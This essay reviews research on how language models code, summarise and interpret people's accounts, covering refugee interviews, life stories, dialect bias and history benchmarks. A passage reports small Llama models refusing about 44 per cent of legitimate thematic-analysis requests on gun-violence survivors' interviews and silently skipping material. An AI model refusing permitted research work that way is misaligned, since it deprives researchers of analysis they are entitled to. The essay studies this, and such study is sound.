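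Clearer codebooks are still worth writing. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He and Brandt, 2026) tested four open models on coding news about political events. Adding definitions, examples and rules for hard cases to the label names raised the models' average score from 0.46 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect. However, reversing the order of the codebook's entries changed 21 per cent of the labels the models assigned. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) had already found that every model it tested was sensitive to order.

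### Parents' hopes in Cox's Bazar

The most detailed study of errors in coding a particular community's answers concerns the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people from Myanmar, many of whom live in refugee camps around Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) used 2,407 interviews in which refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Each interview had about 13 questions, and answers averaged 14 words.

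Trained sociologists read some of the interviews closely, developed 25 categories from them and coded 789 interviews by hand. The study uses 19 of these categories. Some distinguish ambitions, which are concrete goals such as becoming a doctor, from aspirations, which are less tangible, such as living with dignity. Aspirations can be religious or secular. Other categories cover what parents could do to help, including whether they had the money and whether they were relying on God.

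Ashwin and colleagues then had three language models, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two versions of Llama 2, code English machine translations of the interviews. For each category, they gave the models four worked examples and instructions like those a human coder would get, and had each model explain its reading before choosing a label. For comparison, they trained a small classifier for each category using only the sociologists' codes. They tested the language models and the classifiers on 200 interviews they had held back.

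The classifiers agreed with the sociologists on 96.9 per cent of decisions, ChatGPT on 90.9 per cent and the Llama models on about 85 per cent. ChatGPT therefore made roughly three times as many errors as the classifiers, which were much smaller programs. Accuracy overstates performance when categories are rare, because a program that never used a category found in 4 per cent of answers would still be 96 per cent accurate on that category. The classifiers also beat every language model in 18 of the 19 categories on F1, a measure that penalises such omissions.

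The classifiers had an advantage because they had learned from hundreds of interviews coded by the same people who set the test, while ChatGPT got four examples per category. A researcher with no human codes could not have used the classifiers. Ashwin and colleagues reply that researchers need some human codes anyway, to check whether a language model's errors are harmless.

All three models applied most categories too often, and they overused some categories far more than others. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' codes, but about 3 times as common in ChatGPT's. Someone who used ChatGPT's codes would have described these parents' hopes as much more secular than the sociologists found them to be.

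The models' errors also varied with who was speaking. Ashwin and colleagues tested whether interviewees' characteristics, such as refugee status, gender and education, could predict each method's errors. They found strong evidence that they could in many categories for the language models. The small classifiers showed evidence of this in one category out of 19, about what chance alone would produce at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

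In one case the errors changed the answer to a research question. In the sociologists' coding, refugees expressed low educational ambitions for their children more often than hosts did. In ChatGPT's coding, the difference was reversed and no longer statistically significant. ChatGPT's coding also suggested that parents were more likely to have low ambitions for sons than for daughters, which the sociologists' coding did not support.

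Ashwin and colleagues suggest that the models had "pre-conceptions" from their training data, in which neither the Rohingya nor the topic is well represented. That is plausible, and the excess of secular codes fits the secular lean of models' survey answers. But the study had no well-documented community for comparison, so it can't separate a data gap from other causes. Translation is the obvious alternative, because interviews in Rohingya were translated into Bengali before a program translated them into English, and the extra step may have damaged refugees' answers more than hosts'. The classifiers performed much better on the same interviews, so the meaning can't have been lost entirely, although their developers could also choose other ways of representing the text, which may have helped.

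These models are now old. Ashwin and colleagues (2025) added Llama 3, a model from 2024, to the keywords of the journal version, published in *Sociological Methods & Research*. They still conclude that small models trained on human codes produce less error and bias, but they now write that training such a model "may be preferable", where the 2023 version had "probably preferable". Neither version shows how the models of late 2026 would perform.

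### How uneven errors distort a comparison

Suppose human coders find 600 secular and 500 religious aspirations in 10,000 answers, a ratio of 1.2. If a model finds all of these but wrongly adds others, the ratio can become 3.

| | Secular | Religious | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human coders' count | 600 | 500 | 1.2 |
| Wrongly added by the model | 1,500 | 200 | |
| Model's count | 2,100 | 700 | 3.0 |

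The model is 85 per cent accurate on the secular category and 98 per cent accurate on the religious one. Its average of 91.5 per cent is close to ChatGPT's score across all 19 categories, so an error of this size can be easy to miss when the overall score is respectable.

The ratio rises to 3 only because the model labels answers as secular hopes much more readily than as religious ones. If it had overused both categories equally, wrongly adding 1,000 answers to each, the count would have been 1,600 to 1,500, and the ratio would have fallen to 1.07.

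Comparing two groups of people requires one more step. The share of a group that a model puts in a category is:

counted share = (true share × share of true cases found) + (share not in the category × share of those wrongly added)

Suppose there are 1,000 interviews with refugees and 1,000 with hosts, and the model always finds 80 per cent of the true cases of low educational ambition. How often the model wrongly adds the label varies across the table.

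| Cases wrongly added | Refugees: true | Refugees: counted | Hosts: true | Hosts: counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in both groups | 100 | 125 | 60 | 95 |
| 2% for refugees, 8% for hosts | 100 | 98 | 100 | 152 |
| 2% for refugees, 8% for hosts | 100 | 98 | 60 | 123 |

In the first row, the error rates are the same for both groups. The counts are wrong, and a real difference of 40 interviews appears as 30, but the same group still has the higher count. Equal error rates can't reverse the direction of the difference as long as the model is more likely to apply the label to a true case than to a false one.

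In the second row, as in the clinic's comparison with the townspeople, the groups are identical and the model's errors alone create a difference, which here is 54 interviews. In the third row, the error rates are the same as in the second, but the groups really differ, and the errors reverse the direction of that difference. Much the same happened with ChatGPT's codes for low educational ambition, which showed a difference in the wrong direction.

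### A benchmark in which models did well

More recent evidence on accuracy is much more favorable. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 versions of 20 models in April 2026, counting different reasoning settings of the same model as separate versions. Each version read 150 short transcripts in which a refugee explains what a camp lacks, and chose the main need in each from nine categories. It classified each transcript seven times, and the researchers used its most common answer.

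Two experienced coders had already done the same task with the same definitions. They disagreed on 8 of the 150 transcripts, and a lead researcher settled those cases. The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By convention, coding is considered reliable if alpha is at least 0.80.

| | Alpha |
|---|---|
| The two human coders, compared with each other | 0.938 |
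| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro), compared with the final human codes | 0.922 |
| GPT-5.4, best setting | 0.899 |
| GPT-oss-120b, best setting | 0.876 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | 0.838 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without it | 0.651 |
| Worst model (Mistral Large 3) | 0.169 |

Thirty-two of the 46 versions reached 0.80. Marston and colleagues conclude that several models are about as reliable as experienced coders. That is a fair reading of the alphas but slightly generous, because the human figure compares the two coders with each other, while the model figures compare each model with the final answers. If the lead researcher sided with one of the coders in every dispute, the coders made 8 errors in total, an average of 4 each, while the best model made about 11. But the coders helped write the final answers, so they were bound to do well against them.

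Few aid agencies have two experienced coders and plenty of time. Marston and colleagues point out that busy programme staff often do this work without training, and that the best models may be more consistent than these staff. That seems quite likely, although the benchmark did not include such staff.

Marston and colleagues examined the best version of each of the 14 most reliable models and found that the remaining errors clustered in certain categories. Nearly all the models made a disproportionate number of errors on physical safety, and most did on income and on water and sanitation. Six of the 14 correctly coded fewer than 80 per cent of the 19 transcripts about discrimination. They tended to label the service someone had been refused, so when a clinic turned a patient away because of her identity, they recorded a medical need. An agency that relied on these counts might send the clinic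 another doctor, and the clinic would still refuse to treat her.

Some models also put transcripts that mentioned children under "education needs", although the speakers weren't talking about learning. This is a memory shortcut, a label that a model takes from its stored knowledge (children go to school) without support from the text.

The "other" category matters most for the Tarrel, because a household in mourning would have to go there if the codebook had no entry for mourning. None of the 14 models scored above 91 per cent on the 40 transcripts with needs outside the list, and Marston and colleagues warn that models tend to pick the nearest available category.

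The benchmark's largest weakness is that Claude Opus 4.6, not refugees, wrote all 150 transcripts. It wrote them in English from the researchers' outlines and seven published quotations from refugees. The researchers had good reasons not to use real interviews, because refugees had agreed to interviews about their needs, not to tests of AI systems, and new interviews for that purpose would not have helped them. But if an idiom such as "the house is heavy", or a particular hardship, is missing from both the model's training and its prompt, it will be missing from the transcripts too, and the benchmark can't reveal that models misread it.

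Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the models tested, but it scored 0.853, below several competitors, so recognising its own writing doesn't seem to have helped it much. A subtler problem is that text written by another model may be easier for all the models to categorise than a translated conversation with a tired person in a tent.

Three of the six authors also have a conflict of interest because they work for Kobo, whose data-collection platform, KoboToolbox, offers AI-assisted coding. The team disclosed this, kept the human coders out of the work on prompts, and published the results for all 46 versions, including those that performed very badly. Still, a replication by researchers with no commercial interest would be very useful.

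Even if all its figures are correct, the benchmark does not contradict the main finding from Cox's Bazar, because it measured how often models were right overall, not whether their errors varied between real groups of people. It does suggest that newer models make far fewer errors than GPT-3.5 did, which limits how much harm uneven errors can do.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) defend the models more broadly in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. The three researchers and 13 models independently coded texts from 14 political science studies, using the same codebooks. In the seven tasks where the humans agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. The models also tended to disagree about the texts that divided the humans. When the researchers clarified one vague codebook, agreement among the humans rose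 from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too.

These results suggest that a model isn't always wrong when it departs from a human code. Some of ChatGPT's "errors" about aspirations may have been defensible readings of ambiguous answers. But ambiguity alone doesn't explain why the disagreements varied with refugee status. Agreement between models and humans is reassuring only if the humans understand the speakers. Three graduate students and 13 models could all misread the heavy house as "low mood" and still reach a perfect alpha.

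In all these studies, the models were given a fixed codebook, which makes the job easier. Marston and colleagues cite research on medical education in which GPT-4 had to invent its own categories, and the researchers judged 42 per cent of them unreasonable. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) tried this kind of open coding on interviews with survivors of gun violence. The models initially produced about 3,000 different codes, and the study reports bias against African American English and the survivors' experiences of trauma. But its human coders needed more than ten times as many hours.

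### Correcting the counts with a human-coded sample

Researchers can keep most of the time savings and still find systematic errors by having experts code a random part of the data. They compare the experts' codes with the model's codes for the same answers, then use the difference to adjust the model's total. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) calls this adjustment a "rectifier". In its simplest form:

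corrected share = model's share in all the data + (experts' share − model's share) in the sample

In the second row of the earlier table, the groups were in fact identical, but the model counted 9.8 per cent of refugees and 15.2 per cent of hosts. Experts could then code 200 randomly chosen interviews from each group. If the model had applied the label to 30 of the host interviews and the experts apply it to 20, the model's figure is 5 percentage points too high, and the corrected figure is 10.2 per cent. If the model had applied it to 19 of the refugee interviews and the experts apply it to 20, the refugee figure rises from 9.8 to 10.3 per cent. The false difference between the groups shrinks from 5.4 percentage points to 0.1.

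The sample has to be random. If the experts code only the answers that look interesting, the model's errors on those may differ from its errors on the rest. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) extends the method to more complex statistical analysis. It requires researchers to know each document's chance of selection, which can't be zero. Picking 100 documents at random from 10,000, for example, gives each a 1 in 100 chance.

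*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that simply replacing the model's codes with the experts' wherever both exist can leave bias in the results. In the example, this would correct only the 200 interviews in each group that experts had read. The other 800 would keep their errors, so the false difference would shrink only from 5.4 points to about 4.3.

Correction removes the bias on average, but any single corrected figure can still be off by chance. For the refugees in the example, the corrected figure has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. With only the experts' 200 codes, the margin would be 3.7 points, so the model has helped. For the hosts, the margin is 3.7 points with or without the model, because its codes contain so many errors that this simple correction gains nothing from them. More elaborate methods adjust how much weight the model's codes get and could do somewhat better.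 *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* notes that researchers have no formula for predicting when correction will beat paying experts to code more answers.

How long hand coding takes depends mostly on how much data there is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide for business researchers, recommends that experts code a sample, typically 5 to 10 per cent of the data. The human coders in the humanitarian benchmark each took 7.5 hours to code 150 transcripts, or three minutes per transcript. At that speed, one person would need 25 to 50 hours to code 5 to 10 per cent of 10,000 answers, and 500 hours to code them all. The sociologists in Cox's Bazar coded a much larger share, about a third of their interviews, but they used the codes to train classifiers as well as to check the models.

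A percentage is a bad guide to how many answers to check from a small community. Five per cent of the clinic's 200 Tarrel answers is only 10. The chatbot mislabelled 20 of the 200, so a random 10 would have about a one in three chance of including no mislabelled answers, and the nurse would then conclude that the labels were correct. With 20 answers, the chance is still about one in nine.

The correction also pulls the counts towards what the human coders believe. If they have never heard of a heavy house, they will make the same mistake as the chatbot, and the comparison will show no error to correct. The clinic needs at least one coder who knows what the Tarrel mean. That person could read all 200 answers in about ten hours, and the clinic would then not need the chatbot's codes.

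## Summarising people's accounts and filling in what they did not say

The nurse could have asked the chatbot for a one-page summary of what her patients wrote instead of a breakdown of the reasons. A summary gives a model much more freedom than a codebook does, because the model chooses what to include, sets the tone and draws an overall conclusion from the answers. Several very different summaries may all be accurate.

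Suppose one patient, a widow of 70, wrote a page instead of a line. Her brother drowned in the year of the move. She sewed school uniforms for 30 years and disliked it. She misses appointments because the bus to the clinic runs beside the reservoir, and she can't bear to look at it. A chatbot might write that she "overcame early loss through hard work, but finds transport a challenge". No part of that is exactly false, but it leaves out the reservoir, so the clinic might offer her a free bus pass, which wouldn't solve her problem.

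A model that can confirm a fact may still leave it out of a longer answer. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on nine peoples who live on both sides of China's south-western border, such as the Hani, whose relatives in Thailand are called the Akha. The models answered yes-or-no questions about connections across the border and, separately, open questions on the same subjects. Another model scored the open answers from 4 to 12, giving low scores to those that treated a people as one country's minority. The average was 8.50 when the model had got the matching yes-or-no question right and 8.35 when it had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one case a model confirmed that the Hani and Akha share a culture, but denied any connection when asked to describe that culture.

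The problem was far from universal. Sun and colleagues found single-nation accounts in 10.1 per cent of GPT-5.1's English answers and 62.6 per cent of DeepSeek's Chinese ones. The yes-or-no questions were also fairly easy, because they asked about connections that exist, so a model inclined to agree would get them right without knowing much. The result therefore suggests that a correct short answer doesn't guarantee a good long one, but it is weaker evidence that knowledge makes no difference.

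### Life stories in a few paragraphs

*Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of how models summarise people's own accounts. It uses interviews from a long-running psychological study in which 154 Black and white Americans described their lives chapter by chapter, as if they were books. This part of the interview averaged about 3,500 words. The transcripts have never been public, so the models can't have been trained on them.

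Subbiah and colleagues had three small open models, two versions of Llama and one of Qwen, summarise each story five times and list the person's core values. They measured how closely each summary matched the interviewee's wording and meaning, and used word lists and similar tools to measure changes in emotion and in how warm or competent the person seemed. They also repeated the summaries with one added sentence that gave the person's race and gender. The transcript was the same both times, so a consistent change in the listed values must have come from that sentence.

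Some of the errors changed the meaning of people's accounts. A Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities with few positive experiences of white people, and a summary described this as "hatred for white people". Another summary was of a man who had done well at school before family circumstances contributed to an addiction. It left out the school years and stated that his whole life had revolved around addiction.

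Other summaries left out the worst things that had happened. One woman spoke at length about being molested as a child, but her summary didn't mention it. The summaries of another interview consistently omitted a brother's death. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the abuse may have been left out because safety training discourages models from producing disturbing content.

The most common themes were resilience, family and personal growth. Subbiah and colleagues connect this to language models' known tendency to end stories on a hopeful note. The prompt probably contributed too, because it asked how each person finds meaning in life and what their core values are, questions that favour positive themes over ones like grief. Many interviewees may also have described themselves as resilient. Nobody listed the themes of all 154 stories by hand, so the study can't show how far the models overused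 these three.

Adding a sentence about the interviewee's race and gender changed the values the models listed for the same stories, so these differences came from the models. When the prompt stated that the interviewee was a Black man, all three models became less likely to list self-awareness or growth among his values. Llama 8B listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women.

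Summaries of white men's stories showed the largest relative increases in competence, as expected. Unexpectedly, the models changed the emotional content of men's stories, both Black and white, more than women's, and white women's stories often lost as much of their meaning as Black interviewees' stories did.

These effects were often small, and Subbiah and colleagues accept that some of the models may be good enough to use. They compared four groups on many measures, so a few of the differences may be due to chance. For the expert check, just three psychology students, one of them a doctoral student, read eight interviews and judged the summaries. The students agreed with each other only moderately. They found racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black interviewees' stories, but only four interviewees were Black.

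The study also suggests that larger models may be more biased, partly because the smallest of the three produced the fewest stereotypes. That is little more than a guess, since the largest model has only about eight billion parameters. Using small models was still realistic, because the agreement protecting the interviewees' privacy prohibited sending transcripts to a commercial service, and many organisations that hold sensitive testimony have similar obligations.

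### A portrait of the model as a reader

Researchers who interpret interviews often publish a positionality statement, which describes their own backgrounds. Subbiah and colleagues quote one from a related project, in which one author describes herself as an Indian American in her late twenties with immigrant parents, and another describes himself as a white man in his late sixties who grew up in a segregated city. Readers can then consider what each author might have noticed or missed.

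A model has no personal background to disclose, so Subbiah and colleagues propose a "positionality portrait", a chart of how one model's summaries differ between groups in a given set of interviews. A psychologist could consult it before deciding which model to use or which comparisons to avoid. Based on their own charts, the researchers advise against using the models they tested to compare experiences across racial groups or to analyse men's emotions.

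The portrait is easy to produce and more informative than a general warning about bias. However, it records only differences associated with race and gender, so it misses anything a model does to everybody, and the pull towards resilience barely shows up in it. If the clinic had surveyed only the Tarrel, and a model had misread every heavy house in the same way, the chart would have had no other group to compare them with, and someone would still have had to read the answers to find the mistake.

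### Tone and omission in other kinds of text

Summaries can shift the tone of the original in either direction. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested four older models on news interviews and product reviews. Between 7.3 and 8.6 per cent of the interview summaries turned neutral material negative, and at least 8.9 per cent turned negative material neutral. Among the review summaries, the most common change was from positive to neutral.

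*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI-powered web browsers summarised news fairly well. When the summaries added fear or negativity, it was mainly because they kept a criticism but dropped the context that softened it. The individual facts were usually right. These results may not carry over to life stories, because journalists put the main point near the top so that readers can skim, while a person telling a life story may mention the most important event late, once and indirectly.

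Even a rewrite that keeps the events can change how a person comes across. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had models revise personal narratives and found that the revisions used fewer contractions and fewer words such as "I" and "me". In one narrative, a school leaver describes a break-up in long, tumbling sentences that end in tears. The model's version has the tidy sentence "Even so, I am absolutely broken." A researcher who studies how people talk about loss would need the original sentence structure, which the revision loses.

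### Looking for themes without a codebook

Summarising many people's accounts also means deciding whose views to include. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten public questions, and had 18 models summarise them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. Any summary has to leave something out. But if 12 of the 200 Tarrel patients stay away because a receptionist mocks their accent, the clinic needs to see those 12 answers more than any others.

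Social researchers have a more careful method called thematic analysis, in which they label passages with short descriptions and gradually group the labels into themes. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (Markelius, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) compares how a human expert and Claude Sonnet 4.6 analysed interviews with 31 disabled university students who had tried a robot and a voice assistant as sources of support.

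Claude's themes overlapped with the expert's more than chance would explain, scoring 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The study had only one human analyst, so it does not show how well two people working independently would have agreed, and they may not have matched closely either. Agreement also varied by theme. Passages that the expert had grouped under sensitivity to disability mostly ended up together in Claude's analysis, while those about power and control were spread across three of Claude's themes.

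Markelius and colleagues then looked closely at six passages. In one, a disabled student worried that robots might have built-in "sexism, racism, and ableism". The expert named ableism in the label, while Claude referred to "AI bias and discrimination". Claude's label covers all three worries, but a reader of the finished analysis would not learn that a disabled student had named prejudice against disabled people.

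Another of the six passages is less convincing. A student complained that the robot was lifelike at first but then wouldn't let the conversation continue. The expert labelled this "Lifelike", while Claude's label was about the robot interrupting. One of the researchers rated Claude's label poorly grounded, but it arguably captures the complaint better than the expert's. The study used six passages and one rater, so it can illustrate how meanings get lost but can't show how often this happens.

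In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, two small Llama models refused an average of 44 per cent of requests to identify themes in interviews with 21 Black men from the Washington, DC, area who had survived gun violence. The refusals most often cited descriptions of violence as too graphic. The models almost always refused when a transcript contained a racial slur, even if the speaker wasn't using it as an insult. They also refused many passages about race and sex, which were among the subjects the interviewers had set out to study.

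The refusal rate had no clear relationship with the scores. In the best experiments, the models' lists matched all 11 of the human coders' final categories. But those lists ran to thousands of labels, and a list that long will match most things. At most a seventh of the labels matched anything the humans had found. A researcher could therefore have reported that the model found every category without realising that it had skipped nearly half of the material. Both models date from 2024, and Llama models are known to be cautious, so others may refuse less.

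A neutral label can also hide hostility. In *Large Language Models and the challenge of analyzing discriminatory discourse*, Breazu, Schirmer and colleagues had GPT-4 analyse YouTube comments about Roma migrants in Sweden. The Roma are a people long persecuted in Europe. One of GPT-4's categories, "Economic Concerns and Welfare Debates", included comments that accused Roma of exploiting the benefits system.

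An earlier version of the research, *Large Language Models and Thematic Analysis* (2024), reports that experts found GPT-4's categories sensible and comparable to a human researcher's. The later article puts more emphasis on their blandness, and argues that broad, neutral categories miss the political and cultural force of what people write. Both assessments could be right, because GPT-4 seems to have grouped the comments reasonably but given the group a name too neutral to convey the accusation in them.

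### Filling silences from memory

A summary can also contain details that were not in the original account. The clearest test uses celebrities, because researchers can check what information a model already has about them.

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) wrote short texts about ordinary people who shared names with 995 celebrities with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. Some texts contradicted the celebrity's life, for example by describing a plumber in Winnipeg, and others gave no relevant information. They also put up to four control names per celebrity, including an invented one, in the same texts. They then asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna to label each person's occupation, age group, country and gender from the text alone, or to answer that they couldn't determine it.

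When the text contradicted information the models had memorised, they followed the text, and under the standard instructions none of their labels came from memory. Claude and Gemini also did well when the text gave no information, and never supplied an occupation, age or country from memory.

When told only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and grows vegetables, GPT-5.6 Luna labelled her occupation as entertainment. Across texts that did not state an occupation, it gave the celebrity's real occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it gave the same label to the invented name. The instructions made a large difference, as the table shows.

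| Instruction to GPT-5.6 Luna | Occupation (points) | Age group (points) | Country (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| Work as fast as possible | 20.0 | 16.8 | 11.0 |
| Inaccurate labellers will be removed | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 |
| Bonus for each specific answer | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 |
| Reminder that the person may merely share a famous name | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Name replaced by a placeholder | 0 | 0 | 0 |

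Threatening the model for inaccuracy made the problem worse, which makes some sense if accuracy means being right about the world. Under the standard instructions, 98.6 per cent of the unsupported labels were true of the celebrity, so a researcher who checked them against an encyclopaedia would have found almost nothing to correct. "Entertainment", for example, is true of Sheryl Crow, but it is wrong as a report of what the text contained.

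The two safeguards in the last rows removed the effect completely. The reminder adds a single sentence saying that the person in the text isn't the public figure. It also made GPT-5.6 Luna too cautious about gender, even when pronouns made it clear, and the model's accuracy on those texts fell from 85.9 to 77.7 per cent. Replacing the name raised the same figure to 100 per cent, but that method needs reliable software to find the names, and it is no use when the name itself matters to the research.

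Memory also affected judgements that have no correct answer. In job applications with almost no information, a famous name raised Gemini's rating of the applicant's leadership by 0.28 points on a ten-point scale. Gemini had a perfect score on the labelling test, so a model that leaves a factual field blank may still judge a person differently because of their name.

### From famous people to communities

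Wang and Song tested famous individuals rather than communities, so applying their result to the Tarrel is an inference. It seems reasonable that a model that adds an occupation to its description of Sheryl Crow might also add a religion, a job or a grievance to its description of a patient because of the name of her people, but the two cases differ in important ways.

A model learns facts about a celebrity as an individual, but what it learns about a people is a generalisation, which can be true of most members and false of the person who wrote the answer. The details it adds would therefore be less accurate than the celebrity labels were. They might also be rarer for an obscure community, since GPT-5.6 Luna added unstated details only for names it recognised, and did so most for people who had been in the public eye continuously. A model trained on barely any text about the Tarrel has little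 to add about them, unless it draws on text about neighbouring peoples.

*CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. It used about 1,300 social media posts in which people described suicidal thoughts or other distress without mentioning their identity. Goel and colleagues added a sentence such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White" to the start of each post and asked six models to reply. They then used another model to judge whether each reply blamed the writer's distress on that identity.

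The models recognised suicide risk and recommended crisis services at nearly the same rates for minority and majority writers, but their explanations differed. In one post, the writer was worried about rent, among other things. When the post began with "I'm White", the reply mentioned "financial worries", and when it began with "I'm an immigrant", the same part of the reply mentioned "your immigration status".

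Such replies were uncommon overall. Gemini 3.8 Flash blamed a minority identity in 4.6 per cent of its replies to one set of suicidal posts and 8.7 per cent in another, compared with 0.5 per cent or less for majority identities. A small Qwen model had similar rates, and the other four models had much lower ones. Rates were highest for immigrants, at 14 and 34 per cent from Gemini, while the rate for Muslim writers never exceeded 1.6 per cent.

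The design probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. Someone who opens a message about their distress with "I'm an immigrant" usually means it to be relevant, and a human reader might draw the same conclusion. Goel and colleagues point out that an unsupported explanation may still be correct, since immigration status does cause many people distress. But a good counsellor would have asked whether it was the cause, because the writer hadn't said so.

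Detailed instructions developed with a clinician cut the rate to below 1 per cent. They also made the models mention identity less in general, which could be a loss for a writer whose identity is part of the problem.

### What a dialect leads a model to assume

People can reveal their background without naming it, and models respond to those cues too. The standard early study, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), adapted a method from accent research in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and describe each speaker. Models associated more negative traits with text in African American Language, which is scarce in training corpora, than with equivalent text in standard American English. According to *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026),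 they also assigned speakers of African American Language less prestigious jobs and judged them more harshly in criminal cases.

Newer models still do something similar. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about the people in short texts. One experiment changed only a person's first name, and the other gave the same content in standard English and in African American Language.

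Names had small effects. For example, models described people with names common among Black Americans as self-disciplined 6 percentage points less often than people with names common among white Americans. In hiring decisions, all 19 models favoured people with the Black names, by an average of 3 points. Törnberg suspects that developers have trained against the best-known form of hiring bias and overcorrected.

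Dialect had much larger effects, and on hiring its effect was reversed. Models called the writer hireable 30 points less often when the text was in African American Language. They were also 18 points less likely to describe the writer as intelligent and 15 points more likely to detect anger. The biggest gaps were for professional tone (77 points) and whether the writer seemed educated (69 points).

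The figure for professional tone is the least troubling, because the question is partly about convention, and a lower rating could reasonably reflect that many employers expect standard English. Convention can't explain why the same message would seem angrier or its writer less intelligent. The texts may have inflated all the gaps, because Törnberg made them by adding features from a list of the dialect's grammar to 35 short passages, and real speakers may not use so many at once.

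*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by starting with 2,019 real tweets, which paid workers had rewritten in standard English. Three models rated each version from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated one tweet at a time, they generally favoured standard English, but most gaps were small or moderate. When they rated both versions together, the gaps usually grew, by an average of 52 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. Several other versions of Llama didn't consistently show this increase, so it may depend on the model.

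There is less evidence from outside the United States. Kondapally and colleagues cite research by Bui and colleagues in which models attached more negative traits to some German dialects than to standard German. In McKenna and Tshuma's study, ChatGPT was given just the first name of one of the researchers, Sioux, for a character, and it placed her in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When McKenna tried again while logged in to her own account, the character became a South African academic who drinks rooibos tea. These examples show how readily a model supplies a background that nobody gave it, although inventing details isn't a mistake in a story.

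None of these experiments tested summaries of long interviews, so it is still unclear how much dialect affects them. The side-by-side effect could distort the nurse's survey if she pasted in answers from the Tarrel and the other townspeople together and asked which group understood its treatment better. The Tarrel write the national language with their own grammar, and a model might mistake that for confusion about insulin. She could check by rewriting a few of their answers in the standard form and asking again. If the model then rated the Tarrel's understanding higher, their grammar had affected its first answer.

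## Answering questions about disputed and thinly recorded histories

The nurse can check a summary of her survey against what her patients wrote, but she has nothing to check a history of the Tarrel against. The chatbot's version of that history depends on which records survived, who wrote them and in which languages.

On 1 December 1944, troops under French command fired on West African soldiers at Thiaroye, a military camp outside Dakar in Senegal. The soldiers had fought for France, many had spent years in German prison camps, and they were demanding back pay. The French army usually put the death toll at 35. In 2025, a committee of researchers appointed by Senegal's government judged a toll of 300 to 400 more credible.

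Suppose a student asks a chatbot how many men died at Thiaroye. The surviving records may be too thin to establish a number, but the model may give one anyway. The army wrote most of those records, so the model may also repeat the army's account of why its troops fired. And the answer may depend on whether the student asks in English, French or Wolof, Senegal's most widely spoken language. Researchers have mostly studied these three failures separately, and on other historical topics.

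### Too little recorded

*Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest test of what models know about poorly documented societies. The test uses about 36,000 entries from Seshat, a databank in which researchers have been recording since 2011 what historians and archaeologists know about past societies. The entries cover some 600 societies, most of which existed between the Neolithic and the Industrial Revolution.

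Each question names a society, a period and a trait, such as writing, and has four possible answers: present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent. "Inferred" means that direct evidence is sparse or missing but indirect evidence suggests whether the trait was present. If nobody has found a kingdom's laws, for example, but a neighbour's letters mention its judges, a historian might record courts as "inferred present".

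A model could have answered 47 per cent of the questions correctly by always choosing "present". Hauser and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on each of the four answers. Always choosing "present" scores 25 per cent on this measure, the same as guessing. The seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored between 33.6 and 46.0 per cent, and GPT-4 Turbo scored highest.

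Failure to tell evidence from inference accounted for only some of the models' errors. When Hauser and colleagues scored only "present" and "absent", the models got between 57.6 and 63.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

In its press release about the study, *Can ChatGPT Pass a PhD-Level History Test?*, the Complexity Science Hub answers "not yet". But no historians took the test, so nobody knows what a person with a PhD would score. An expert on ancient Rome might do badly on questions about the Chuuk Islands in Micronesia, which the test also covers.

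In the same press release, Peter Turchin, one of the researchers, says the models are much more limited on past societies, "especially those located outside North America and Western Europe". The regional scores provide little support for this.

| Region | Areas studied | GPT-4 Turbo (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 5 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Central and South Asia | 6 | 46.7 | 45.3 |
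| North America | 2 | 46.3 | 45.2 |
| North Africa and West Asia | 5 | 46.1 | 43.8 |
| East and Southeast Asia | 7 | 44.7 | 44.1 |
| Europe | 5 | 44.4 | 43.4 |
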